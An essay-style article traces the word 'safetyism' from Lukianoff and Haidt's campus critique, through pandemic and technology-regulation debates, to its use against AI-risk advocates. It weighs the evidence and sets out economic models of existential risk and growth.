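# The word "safetyism" and its use against AI caution

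## What did Lukianoff and Haidt mean by "safetyism"?

"Safetyism" is a disapproving term for a culture in which people treat safety as a value that nothing else may outweigh. Greg Lukianoff, a free-speech lawyer and head of the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, popularized the word in their 2018 book *The Coddling of the American Mind*. The book is about American universities, where since about 2013 some students had asked for warnings before upsetting course material ("trigger warnings"), for "safe spaces", and for the withdrawal of invitations to speakers whose views they considered harmful. People soon used the word outside universities, and from 2023 opponents of AI regulation applied it to people who worry about advanced AI. Whether it fits them depends partly on its original meaning.

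### The definition

In *The Untruth of Fragility*, the book's first chapter, Lukianoff and Haidt define safetyism as "a culture or belief system in which safety has become a ...". People who hold a sacred value refuse to weigh it against money, convenience or other ordinary goods. Most people often make such trade-offs with safety, as when they drive to see friends despite a small chance of a crash. Under safetyism, people stop making these trade-offs, and safety comes first "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger".

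The chapter opens at a preschool in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2009. A teacher told new parents that the school banned peanuts, all other nuts, and anything from a factory that processed nuts. Haidt, whose son was about to start there, asked whether any child in the class had a nut allergy, since the parents might relax part of the ban if none did. The teacher stopped anyone from answering and said these were the rules whether or not they affected anyone in the class. The ban may have been sensible, and Lukianoff and Haidt write that one can't blame the school for its caution. But the teacher would not let the parents find out how large the danger was, and that kind of refusal is central to the definition of safetyism.

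At the end of the chapter, Lukianoff and Haidt add the word "reasonable", describing safetyism as an obsession with removing threats that leaves people unwilling to make "reasonable trade-offs". Under the earlier wording, an observer can recognise safetyism by asking whether people will weigh safety against anything at all. With the added word, the observer must also know which trade-offs are reasonable, and that depends on the size of the danger. Two people who disagree about the danger will then disagree about who is guilty of safetyism, and they can't resolve this by appealing to the definition.

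Lukianoff and Haidt also object to extending the word "safety" to cover feelings. They accept most physical protection. Between 1978 and 1985 all fifty American states made car seats compulsory for children, parents childproofed their homes, and child deaths fell steeply, which Lukianoff and Haidt call "a very good thing". Oberlin College used the word in the broader sense in 2014, when it urged its teachers to use trigger warnings to show students that they cared about their safety. It also told them that using the wrong pronoun for a student impaired that student's safety in the classroom.

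Lukianoff and Haidt call this widening "concept creep", a term they borrow from the Australian psychologist Nick Haslam. In 2016 Haslam traced how psychologists' use of words such as "abuse", "bullying" and "trauma" had changed since the 1980s. The words had spread downward to milder cases and outward to new kinds of case. In 1980 the standard American manual of psychiatry reserved post-traumatic stress disorder for people who had lived through something that would distress almost anyone, such as war, rape or torture. Divorce and ordinary bereavement did not qualify. By the early 2000s some therapists counted as trauma anything that a person experienced as harmful and that had lasting bad effects, whether or not it would distress most people. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How safety first ethos is destabilizing US society* (2019), Haslam observed that people now use the word for a divorce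 or the loss of a business.

Refusing trade-offs and widening the idea of safety are separate faults. Someone might refuse every trade-off over a purely physical danger, or might count hurt feelings as a danger and still weigh them against free debate. The formal definition covers only the refusal, while most of the campus examples concern the widening. Later users of the word have often required neither fault. A columnist in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) complained that critics now use it against any attention to safety, including padded playground equipment and school crossing guards. The book gives that usage little support, although Lukianoff and Haidt do say that even the drive for physical safety may in some ways have gone too far.

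### Why protection might backfire

Lukianoff and Haidt argue that safetyism makes people less safe. They take the idea of antifragility from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a statistician and former trader. A china cup is fragile and breaks when dropped. A plastic cup is resilient, so it survives the fall but gains nothing from it. Muscles and immune systems are antifragile, meaning that they need some strain to grow strong and weaken without it. Lukianoff and Haidt agree with Taleb that children are antifragile too.

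They argue that this leads to a feedback loop. Adults remove small risks and upsets, so children get less practice in coping and become easier to upset. The adults take the distress as a sign that the children need more protection, so they remove more risks.

The book's main example is peanut allergy. In the mid-1990s about four in a thousand American children under eight had the allergy; by 2008 it was fourteen in a thousand. Over those years doctors had advised parents of high-risk infants to keep them away from peanuts. The LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy) trial, published in 2015, tested that advice on 640 high-risk infants aged four to eleven months. Half the families avoided peanuts, and the other half gave the child a peanut snack at least three times a week. At age five, 17% of the children who had avoided peanuts were allergic, compared with 3% of those who had eaten them,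 a reduction of about four-fifths. The charity Food Allergy Research & Education gives the same figure in *Celebrating the 10th Anniversary of the LEAP Study* (2025).

The trial's result is solid, and an earlier comparison points the same way. Keet recounts in *Can we finally eat that peanut* that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain, where infants ate almost no peanut, as in Israel, where they ate it regularly. But the book claims more than the trial supports. Lukianoff and Haidt write that allergies were surging "precisely because" adults had shielded children, while the researcher they quote says only that the old advice "may have contributed". The trial tested what infants eat at home, not classroom bans that protect three-year-olds who already have the allergy. According to Keet, the researchers also left out about 11% of infants because a skin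 test at the start already showed a large reaction, so exposure was a treatment for children who could still tolerate peanut.

Lukianoff and Haidt accept a similar limit for minds. They write that children need challenges "within limits, and in age-appropriate ways", and that some experiences that don't kill a person still do permanent damage. So their argument covers only stress from which people can recover. It also rests on an analogy, and the way an immune system learns to ignore a protein is weak evidence about how a student responds to an offensive lecture. Lukianoff and Haidt rely on clinical psychology for that step. Therapists treat phobias by exposure. For example, a woman who once panicked in a stuck elevator first looks at one from a distance, later presses the button, and finally rides up one floor. Avoiding elevators would preserve her fear. Lukianoff, who has suffered from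 depression, had learned in cognitive behavioural therapy to challenge distorted thoughts, such as the assumption that a feeling of danger proves there is danger. He thought universities were teaching students to do the opposite.

The book groups these ideas under three "Great Untruths." Safetyism belongs mainly to the first, that hardship leaves people weaker. The other two are that feelings are always a reliable guide and that life is a battle between good people and evil people.

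### Where the word came from

Some websites, including You On AI Encyclopedia's *Safetyism*, mistakenly trace the word to Lukianoff and Haidt's 2015 Atlantic essay *The Coddling of the American Mind*, which has the same title as their later book. The word does not appear in the essay. Its term is "vindictive protectiveness", an impulse to shield students from discomfort and to punish anyone who interferes, even by accident. The essay emphasizes punishment and distorted thinking, and the idea of safety as a sacred value came later.

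*The Coddling of the American Mind* credits Pamela Paresky with coining the word in its acknowledgements. She was Lukianoff's chief research officer at FIRE while he and Haidt were writing the book. Someone may have formed the word independently before then, since it takes only a suffix, but no documented example from before 2018 has surfaced. The complaint that people worry too much about safety is much older. The satirist P. J. O'Rourke was using the phrase "safety Nazi" around 1980, according to the Cato Institute, and in 1982 wrote an article attacking seat belts and safety bumpers.

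### Anecdotes and evidence

Much of the book's campus material consists of incidents. At Brown University, students upset by a debate on sexual assault could go to a room with colouring books, Play-Doh and a video of puppies. Critics object that such stories can't show how common the attitude is, or that it harms anyone. The 2015 essay did cite figures from FIRE, which had recorded at least 240 campaigns since 2000 to keep speakers away from American campuses, and from a 2014 survey in which 54% of college students reported overwhelming anxiety in the past year, up from 49% five years earlier. But that is only about sixteen campaigns a year nationwide, and neither figure shows a link between protecting students and their distress.

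Lukianoff answered in a later piece for FIRE that events had borne him and Haidt out. He pointed to confrontations after 2015 at Yale, Evergreen State, Middlebury and Berkeley, and to a "huge spike" in anxiety and depression among young people, where he and Haidt had expected a modest rise. These developments make the incidents harder to dismiss as oddities. They give less support to the causal claim about overprotection, because much else changed for young people in those years, and Lukianoff and Haidt themselves call overprotection only one of several causes. *What Crisis?* (2026), a study of how people in American higher education explain student distress, treats the story of coddled youth as one of several competing accounts.

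In a 2018 Guardian review of *The Coddling of the American Mind*, Moira Weigel accused Lukianoff and Haidt of telling young people that their troubles were all in their heads. Lukianoff and Haidt had already denied this in the book's introduction, where they write that students' problems are real and that habits of thought determine how much damage those problems do.

The psychologists Jared Celniker, Megan Ringel, Karli Nelson and Peter Ditto published the first direct test in *Personality and Individual Differences* in 2022. In their abstract, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Safetyism and Cognitive Distortions*, they note that Lukianoff and Haidt had cited "evocative anecdotes" and that nobody had yet shown a link between distorted thinking and "safetyism-inspired beliefs". They surveyed 786 students at the University of California, Irvine, who took part online for course credit. The students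 rated how often they fell into ten kinds of distorted thinking, such as catastrophising, and how far they agreed with statements such as "Emotional pain or discomfort is a sign that one is in danger."

Students who reported more cognitive distortions agreed more with the safetyism items, believed more strongly that words can harm, and gave more reasons for using trigger warnings. Sanchez (2022) reported in *Cognitive distortions linked to safetyism beliefs, support for trigger warnings* that the link with the safetyism items held after the researchers controlled for resilience, analytic thinking and other traits. P2P Foundation's *Trigger Warnings* reproduces a note, apparently by Lukianoff and Haidt, that calls the finding "consistent with our claim".

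The finding is consistent with other explanations too, because a correlational study can't show which thing causes the other. Distorted thinking might lead students to these beliefs, the beliefs might distort their thinking, or some third factor might cause both. Celniker and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that distortions might go with extreme beliefs of any sort. They had also created their measure of safetyism for the study. Campus Reform printed six of its items in *Connection between students' 'self-reported cognitive distortions and their endorsement of trigger warnings'*. The item about discomfort as a sign of danger is very close to emotional reasoning, one of the ten distortions, so part of the correlation may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. None of the six measures whether the student would give up some safety for another good, so the study tested the widened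 idea of safety but not safety as a sacred value. All 786 participants came from one university's pool of volunteers, and 653 were women.

A larger survey has the same limit. *Belief in the harmfulness of speech is linked to both progressive ideology* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 956 American adults by Samuel Pratt and colleagues, who built a scale for the belief that words cause lasting psychological harm. High scorers reported more anxiety and depression and less resilience. The belief correlated most strongly with support for censorship by institutions, at 0.52, so the two measures share about 27% of their variation. Pratt pointed out that people who are often the targets of hostile speech may have learned from experience that words hurt.

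To get closer to cause and effect, researchers have to follow people over time. In his undergraduate thesis, *Investigating Intellectual Safetyism*, Pratt (2023) followed 107 first-year students at an elite American university for four weeks. The students reported how often they met with trigger warnings, safe spaces and similar practices. Before and after the four weeks, they rated their own resilience and their attitude to stress, and prepared a short speech at two minutes' notice while Pratt measured their anxiety. He had predicted that exposure would do harm on every measure, but he found no effect on resilience, attitude to stress or anxiety, though students with more exposure did find the speech more demanding. His adviser was Richard McNally, the Harvard psychologist whom the book quotes against trigger warnings. The null result counts against any quick, large effect. Because the study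 was small and short, it is weak evidence against a small effect, or one that builds up over a whole childhood.

The findings on particular practices are mixed. *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) summarises pooled studies suggesting that trigger warnings do not change how people react to upsetting material or whether they avoid it, but do make them more uneasy beforehand. This supports Lukianoff and Haidt's view that the warnings don't help, but undercuts their view that the warnings encourage avoidance. The evidence on safe spaces is more favourable than the book would suggest. Pratt, Jones and colleagues found that students who heard that their classroom was a safe space became more willing to discuss controversial topics, although they also thought the instructor was more in favour of censorship.

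The book's broader idea, that too much protection can weaken people, has firmer support. Pratt reviews research in which people who had experienced moderate adversity reported better mental health than those who had experienced very little or a great deal. He also cites a study that followed children from age three to nine and found something like the book's feedback loop. Early symptoms of attention deficit disorder predicted overprotective parenting at six, which predicted anxiety at nine. These findings are correlations, and they concern parents more than universities. They make the broader idea plausible but don't show that the campus practices in the book have weakened people.

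The people whom critics later called safetyists mostly worry about a different kind of harm. AI safety is the research field and movement that tries to prevent serious harm from AI, especially from very capable future systems. Much of this work focuses on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

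## How did the word reach the debate about AI, and who uses it?

Writers first used "safetyism" about American campuses and began applying it to artificial intelligence about five years later. In between, they applied it to pandemic rules, cautious officials and the regulation of technology, and its meaning changed with its targets.

### From students to officials

In May 2020, during the first Covid lockdowns, the American writer Matthew Crawford used the word in an essay for the British site UnHerd. His city in California had closed its trails to mountain bikers but not to hikers, arguing that group rides spread infection. Hikers there had long used local government against the bikers, and Crawford suspected that the virus had given them a new pretext. He described safetyism as part of a ratchet: the safer people become, the less they tolerate the remaining risk, and officials seldom give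 up emergency powers.

In November 2021 a contributor to Public Discourse (2021), a conservative journal, quoted Lukianoff and Haidt's definition and attacked "COVID-19 Safetyism" as an ally of "Wokeism". The contributor complained that universities required masks indoors but accepted cloth ones, which the contributor thought nearly useless against people without symptoms. This complaint differs from most of those in *The Coddling of the American Mind* because the danger was not trivial. Covid had killed more than 700,000 Americans by then. The dispute was about whether particular measures worked and whether their benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

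That autumn, the journalist Michael Brendan Dougherty moved further from the original meaning in an essay for the think tank American Compass, *On the true nature, and danger, of safetyism*. He began with a quarrel at Yale Law School, where students had complained about a classmate's party invitation and administrators had pressed the classmate to apologise. He thought the students were using a claim of harm to damage a possible rival. He didn't believe they were fragile, since they had fought their way into Yale. In his view, such claims work because people who run institutions fear blame. His local school superintendent sent weekly emails promising to follow the guidelines of three public authorities, but never mentioned that the policy was to mask young children. Dougherty concluded that the superintendent mainly wanted protection from complaints and lawsuits.

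The economist Paul Collier made a similar argument from a family tragedy in Prospect's *Can bureaucracies ever protect you?* (2021). His parents, aged 88 and 90, were frail but clear-minded and wanted to stay in their home of 48 years. One Friday two social workers took them to a care home because they worried about an emergency over the weekend, when no carer would call. On the Tuesday his mother fell out of an unfamiliar high bed and broke her hip, and she died the next day. Collier defines safetyism as "the displacement of judgment by procedure" and says it keeps only the bureaucracy safe. He distinguishes it from ordinary health and safety rules, which may restrict people too much but do aim to protect them.

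Lukianoff and Haidt had described people who sincerely value safety too highly, whereas Dougherty and Collier describe people who use safety as a cover for protecting themselves. Someone who gives up a career to warn that AI could cause human extinction isn't avoiding liability, so the second description doesn't fit them. Collier also complains that bureaucrats attend to the risks on their checklists and miss the ones nobody has listed. He reports that in February 2020 actuaries gave one of Britain's largest life insurers a risk assessment that didn't mention pandemics. People who worry about AI catastrophe are closer to Collier than to his bureaucrats on this point, since they spend their time on a danger with no precedent.

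### From officials to technology

*Anti-growth safetyism*, which Works in Progress published on 12 October 2022, brought the word into arguments about technology. The essay responds to J. Storrs Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2021), which blames regulators for the absence of flying cars, cheap nuclear power and advanced nanotechnology. The essay argues that "regulation" is too broad a name for the cause. A rule that coal plants must fit a certain pollution filter adds to their costs, but the plants can still operate and improve. The essay uses "Anti-Growth Safetyism" to mean nearly insurmountable barriers put up in the name of safety, and the culture behind them. Like Dougherty and Collier, it argues that officials in this culture care more about avoiding blame than about safety. It says that slow approval of Covid vaccines probably caused a few hundred thousand American deaths.

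Their nuclear example is the rule that plants must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Under a fixed limit, a plant that found a cheaper way to comply could pass the saving on to customers. Under the actual rule, the saving makes extra shielding affordable, so a regulator can call a lower dose "reasonably achievable" and require it. The writers call this "an infinite standard" because it uses up the gain from each improvement. As written, the rule doesn't make safety sacred in Lukianoff and Haidt's sense, because the word "reasonably" allows a trade-off between safety and cost. But if the writers are right about how the rule works in practice, nuclear power can never become much cheaper, however safe it already is.

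Hall claimed that the median American household would have earned $185,000 in 2011, three times the real figure, if regulation hadn't grown. He relied on the economists John Dawson and John Seater, who counted the pages of federal regulations over 57 years and estimated that the increase cut annual growth by two percentage points. Works in Progress doesn't accept this as evidence for Hall's story, because most of those pages concern things like workplace signs and financial disclosure, which are a nuisance but didn't stop anyone from building a flying car. International comparisons of how hard it is to start a business don't support his story either, since the United States already does well. Starting a business takes four days there, compared with the 690 it once took in Suriname.

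The writers concede that Hall might still be right, and that nobody can tell, because "there aren't data sets on Anti-Growth Safetyism". The most relevant study they found covers industries in fifteen developed countries and implies that regulation reduces US growth by about one percentage point a year, but it combines all kinds of regulation. They also can't find a country without the problem to compare with. France had somewhat lighter nuclear rules, yet its costs also kept rising after the 1970s, and the French state absorbed them. Without a measure, it is hard to tell whether a society is too cautious or about cautious enough. Critics of safetyism therefore have to argue case by case, and the nuclear case is a fairly strong one.

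Oddly, the essay's main source for the view that markets need regulation is an earlier book by Haidt. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after the essay appeared.

### "Against Safetyism"

By the following spring, AI risk was a public issue. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Nadia Asparouhova recounts in *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, that more than a thousand people signed it at first, many of them AI researchers and engineers. On 17 April Hobart and Huber (2023) responded to the alarm with *Against Safetyism*, an essay in the online magazine Pirate Wires. Byrne Hobart writes a newsletter on finance and technology, and Tobias Huber is a writer and company founder.

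Hobart and Huber open with the scenarios that frighten people, in a passage reproduced in RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism*. They describe two thought experiments that they consider among the most extreme. In "Roko's basilisk", a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. The "paperclip maximizer" is an AI that pursues the goal of making paperclips so single-mindedly that it destroys everything else. Hobart and Huber object that such stories depend on questionable assumptions, and they name four: that engineers can't build safety measures into these systems, that nobody can contain an AI, that future AI will be subject to natural selection, and that a superintelligent AI will "invariably turn evil".

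They then compare AI with earlier technologies. A passage of their book *Boom* (2024), reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), lists the reaction against nuclear energy, the backlash against fracking, and the complaint that space exploration takes money from problems on Earth. They think critics in each case overlooked what society would lose by holding back. Their main conclusion from these cases is that Silicon Valley's preoccupation with alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match human ones, may slow AI down, and that the slowdown could "become an existential risk in itself". They call the ideology of safetyism "a civilizational danger".

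Hobart and Huber's reply to the doom scenarios is weaker than it looks, because people can worry about AI without making those assumptions. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who sympathises with AI safety, sets out the basic case in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He argues that it is possible to build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and that this may happen fairly soon. Unless its makers give it the right goals, it may pursue others at humanity's expense. The machine need not be evil, and the paperclip maximizer isn't. Häggström doesn't say that alignment is impossible, only that nobody has yet presented a convincing plan. Hobart and Huber's objection works against someone who is certain of doom, but much less well against someone who thinks the chance is too high to ignore.

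Hobart and Huber's historical argument is stronger. Holding back a technology does harm, and the people who would have benefited never find out. But a few decades with less nuclear power were not an existential catastrophe. A delay in AI would be one only if it became permanent, or if humanity needed AI in time to survive something else. Hobart and Huber do have a reason to fear delay. Their publisher, Stripe Press, summarises the book as saying that the decades before the 1970s produced transformative inventions at great speed and that the present is stagnant by comparison. A reader who accepts that picture will see more danger in slowing one of the few fields that are moving quickly. The economist Tyler Cowen and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, who share the worry about stagnation, all endorsed the book, according to Keen On America.

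The essay claimed that fears about AI rest on weak assumptions. Mike Solana, who edits Pirate Wires, took a milder position in his introduction to it. He wrote that he was no "blind accelerationist", that AI's potential was unpredictable, and that concern about it was generally justified. He objected to particular complaints, such as that chatbots were breaking up marriages, and called the AI safety people "a little bit out of control". But he ended by suggesting that safetyism was perhaps more dangerous than the worst dangers of AI.

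### Accelerationists and their vocabulary

The most determined opponents of AI safety in those years belonged to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Its name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has close ties to AI safety. Asparouhova traces e/acc to late-night Twitter conversations early in the pandemic among bored, frustrated engineers at large technology companies. One of them, using the name Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had left a large technology company to found his own. He said he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

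In the posts and talks that The New Atlantis quotes, the founders of e/acc call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, or "apocalyptoids", rather than "safetyists". The founders opposed letting fear guide the development of technology, but they did not reject all safety work. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, wrote that "reliability engineering is valuable work" and asked people to stop saying that e/acc opposed research on alignment.

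Andreessen, who added "e/acc" to his online profile, attacked a related idea in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, which listed ideas he considered enemies of progress. A columnist in Prospect quotes six of them: "social responsibility", "stakeholder capitalism", the "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". "Safetyism" is not among the six. The closest is the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that society should hold back a new technology until someone shows it is safe. But a person might adopt that rule after weighing the trade-offs, because the possible harm is irreversible, while someone who holds safety sacred won't weigh them at all. Andreessen's readers could easily confuse the two, especially since he lists the principle alongside ordinary risk management.

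Brian Chau uses the word in his newsletter From the New World, where he reproduced part of an article he had written against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and, in one ending, kill nearly everyone. "The history of innovation offers reason to doubt the safetyists," he wrote. He argued that research fields follow an S-curve, with a burst of rapid discovery and then diminishing returns, and that AI research was already getting harder. This is a substantive argument, although AI progress has since sped up, but it has little to do with safetyism in the original sense of refusing to trade safety against anything else. If he is right about the curve, his opponents have made a bad forecast, which is a different mistake. Chau also wrote that the scenario was "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality", and called its believers "AI Doomers".

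The word has also been used about the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In a footnote to *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), who was on that board, addresses readers who still believe she fired Altman "as part of a safetyist plot", and repeats that the board acted because he was not consistently candid. In the essay itself, she disputes the broader accusation that AI safety belongs to a tradition of "safetyists" who want to eliminate risk no matter what has to be given up.

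### Tyler Cowen's obituary for a movement

Cowen is a more careful critic. In April 2023, on his blog Marginal Revolution, he called people who predicted catastrophe "Doomsters" but said he fully supported funding AI safety. He objected that he had looked for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from advanced AI was high, and had found none. If the chance of disaster were even 30%, he argued, someone should be able to model how it would happen. He added that the lack of such a paper didn't make the claims wrong. Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, replied that the field had been slow to write formal papers, but that a formal model wouldn't settle much. He thought it more useful to establish that an AI might seek power against its makers' wishes, since people who found that credible would want it investigated whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%.

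Cowen had also argued that the effects of AI were too uncertain to predict. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, that people who reason this way go from "we can't predict anything" to "it'll be fine". Such uncertainty doesn't support optimism, and it supports pessimism only if the worst outcomes are so bad that a modest chance of them should decide the matter.

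The word appears in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?*, a May 2024 post in which Cowen quoted his Bloomberg column. He wrote that safety work would continue in companies and government, but that "AI safetyism," as an intellectual movement, "has peaked". He placed the peak at the pause letter of March 2023, which he considered a bad idea that had achieved nothing. Since then, a Senate working group under Chuck Schumer had recommended federal support for AI research and stressed the American lead over China, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released better products. He saw the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures as the largest remaining obstacle.

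In the column, Cowen separates safety work from safetyism. He seems to apply the label to the campaign to slow AI down, and he excludes engineers who make systems reliable. The column was premature as a forecast, because his evidence showed only that the campaign had suffered a defeat in Washington, not that its supporters had given up the argument. In September 2026 the journalist Matthew Yglesias, answering a reader who wanted an international agreement to slow AI down, mentioned that Cowen was still challenging people who worry about AI risk, now to invest according to their fears.

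### A label without hostility

Yglesias himself uses the word quite differently, and not as an insult. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) describes "the basic safetyist thesis" as the view that AI's capabilities will accelerate in a way that transforms the world, and that this has "a nontrivial chance" of leading to human extinction. In the same piece, he criticises optimists for calling everyone with safety concerns a "doomer", a word he thinks has kept the optimists from understanding what those people believe.

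Häggström, who places his own work mostly on the AI safety side, goes further. He writes neutrally of what "AI safetyists" tell him in conversation, much as he might write of economists. Asparouhova also uses "AI safetyists" as the name of a group and not as an attack, but her usage is less neutral. She says they follow the precautionary principle and put avoiding risk ahead of action, and in the same article she welcomes accelerationism as a corrective. Many of the people she names would dispute her description of them.

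Because "safetyism" names one side of the debate, writers with views in between have to say where they stand. An essay from The Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological progress, contains the complaint that concern for safety "has become an obsession" and has stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments. Its author also defends good safety work, including the containment structures around reactors. In a Roots of Progress discussion of the essay, he had to explain that he didn't consider himself a "safetyist", and he called the choice between safetyism and anti-safetyism a false dichotomy.

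### Three senses

By 2026, then, a reader who meets "safetyist" in an article about AI has to work out which of three things the writer means.

"Safetyism" may mean a doctrine of refusing to weigh safety against anything else. Lukianoff and Haidt use the word in this sense, and Toner reports the same accusation. Critics and opponents can support or rebut the accusation by pointing to trade-offs that the accused people refuse or accept. Collier and Works in Progress use a variant, in which officials refuse the trade-off because they fear blame.

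The word may be an insult. Chau could have made the same argument about the history of innovation by writing "the forecasters". His word adds only the suggestion that they needn't be taken seriously, which his remark about mental illness makes explicit.

The word may also name a camp, as in Häggström and Yglesias, whose members share a belief about what advanced AI might do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but wants AI built anyway for its benefits could still be a safetyist in this sense.

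"Safetyist" can be used for someone who thinks AI might kill everyone or for someone who refuses all trade-offs. A person who fits the first meaning doesn't necessarily fit the second, though using the same word for both makes that easy to assume. To find out whether people who fear AI also refuse all trade-offs, one has to look at how they reason about risk and which policies they support.

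## Does AI caution treat safety as a sacred value?

Under Lukianoff and Haidt's definition, people who hold safety sacred insist on it however small the danger. One way to test whether this describes advocates of AI caution is to ask what would change their minds. Those who would let AI development go ahead if the danger were small enough, or the benefits large enough, are making a trade-off, though perhaps a bad one. Those who would refuse no matter how small the danger or how large the benefits fit the definition.

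### Demands for proof

Calls for a ban provide some of the best evidence for the charge. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a "Statement on Superintelligence". Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything. The signatories want its development prohibited until the public agrees to it and there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action*). In the institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio said researchers must learn to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a standard no car or medicine meets. If scientists never reached a consensus, the ban would be permanent, however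 much people lost by it.

Some advocates come close to the wording of the definition. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, because other measures may not reduce the risk "to an acceptable level". It is by one of the researchers behind "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper on how humanity might gradually lose control to AI. "Overriding" is stronger than the wording of a one-sentence statement that hundreds of prominent people signed in 2023. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports that the signers called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

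But the same researcher thinks extinction could be "more likely than not". At those odds almost anyone would give up a great deal for safety, so the demand doesn't show what the researcher would want if the odds were one in a million. A signatory of the 2025 statement did accept some risk, asking in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that it be "very low. Not zero, but far lower than it is now". That threshold is strict, but it is still a trade-off. The proposed prohibition also doesn't cover other kinds of AI, which, according to the statement, may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity".

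An ordinary cost-benefit calculation can also produce a strict threshold that would look like safetyism from the outside. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner model a planner who can adopt an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. In one version, the risk rises as the economy grows, and how much of it the planner tolerates depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it is above one, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast the AI makes the economy grow, because more wealth adds less and less to comfortable lives that extinction would end. If it is one or below, the planner tolerates much more.

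### Surveillance and licences

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is more open to the charge of treating safety as a sacred value. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a "black ball" is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. He writes that a civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to be able to cope with black balls in general, and that in some scenarios it would need this before anyone had invented the technology. People everywhere would give up their privacy to guard against an invention that may not exist.

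Toner calls this probably her least favourite paper on existential risk, but she says it is unclear whether Bostrom was recommending surveillance or only exploring what protection would require. If he was only exploring, a reader can accept his reasoning and still decide that the protection isn't worth the surveillance. Part of her complaint is that people in AI safety concentrate on solutions to black balls and seem not to care how bad those solutions would be if there are no black balls. She suspects that many dangerous technologies are grey, with risks that depend on how a society handles them.

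In 2023 many people in AI safety also wanted governments to license the training of the most capable models. "Frontier AI Regulation", the paper that introduced the idea, offered licensing as one option among several, but Toner recalls that policy people worried about existential risk treated it as their standard recommendation for months. Jason Crawford, the founder of The Roots of Progress, feared a new agency that would demand "proof of safety before approval". In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he warned that AI could end up like nuclear power, with progress stalled for decades.

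The push for licensing was brief. Toner helped run two workshops in August 2023 on how a licensing system might work, and the organisers concluded that such a system wasn't feasible, at least at that time. This is modest evidence against the charge, since people who hold a value sacred don't readily drop a measure because it is impractical.

### Could delay be the greater danger?

Hobart and Huber suggested that slowing AI down could itself become an existential risk. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument, and Cowen quoted an early version of it in 2020 in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk*. Aschenbrenner later developed the argument in detail with the economist Philip Trammell.

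Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the hazard rate, the probability of an existential catastrophe in each period. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−X). If the rate stayed at 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk would reach 1 after 1,000 years. The chance of having survived would then be about 37%, and it would keep falling towards zero. So if some dangerous technology already exists, halting all progress doesn't make people safe. Humanity can survive in the long run only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough for X to stay finite.

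In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilisation passes through each level of technology once, and the risk at that level is the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Moving twice as fast halves that time and therefore the risk. Faster growth may lower the total risk even if it raises the risk in the next few years by bringing dangerous technologies sooner. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances.

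That version gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model, it eventually falls because society gets richer. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and a planner chooses what fraction they actually consume, with a lower fraction making them safer. A poor society values extra consumption enough to accept the risk. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and it has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a curve of the same shape that economists use for inequality. In their numerical example, humanity has about a 65% chance of survival, and suddenly skipping ahead by ten years of growth raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

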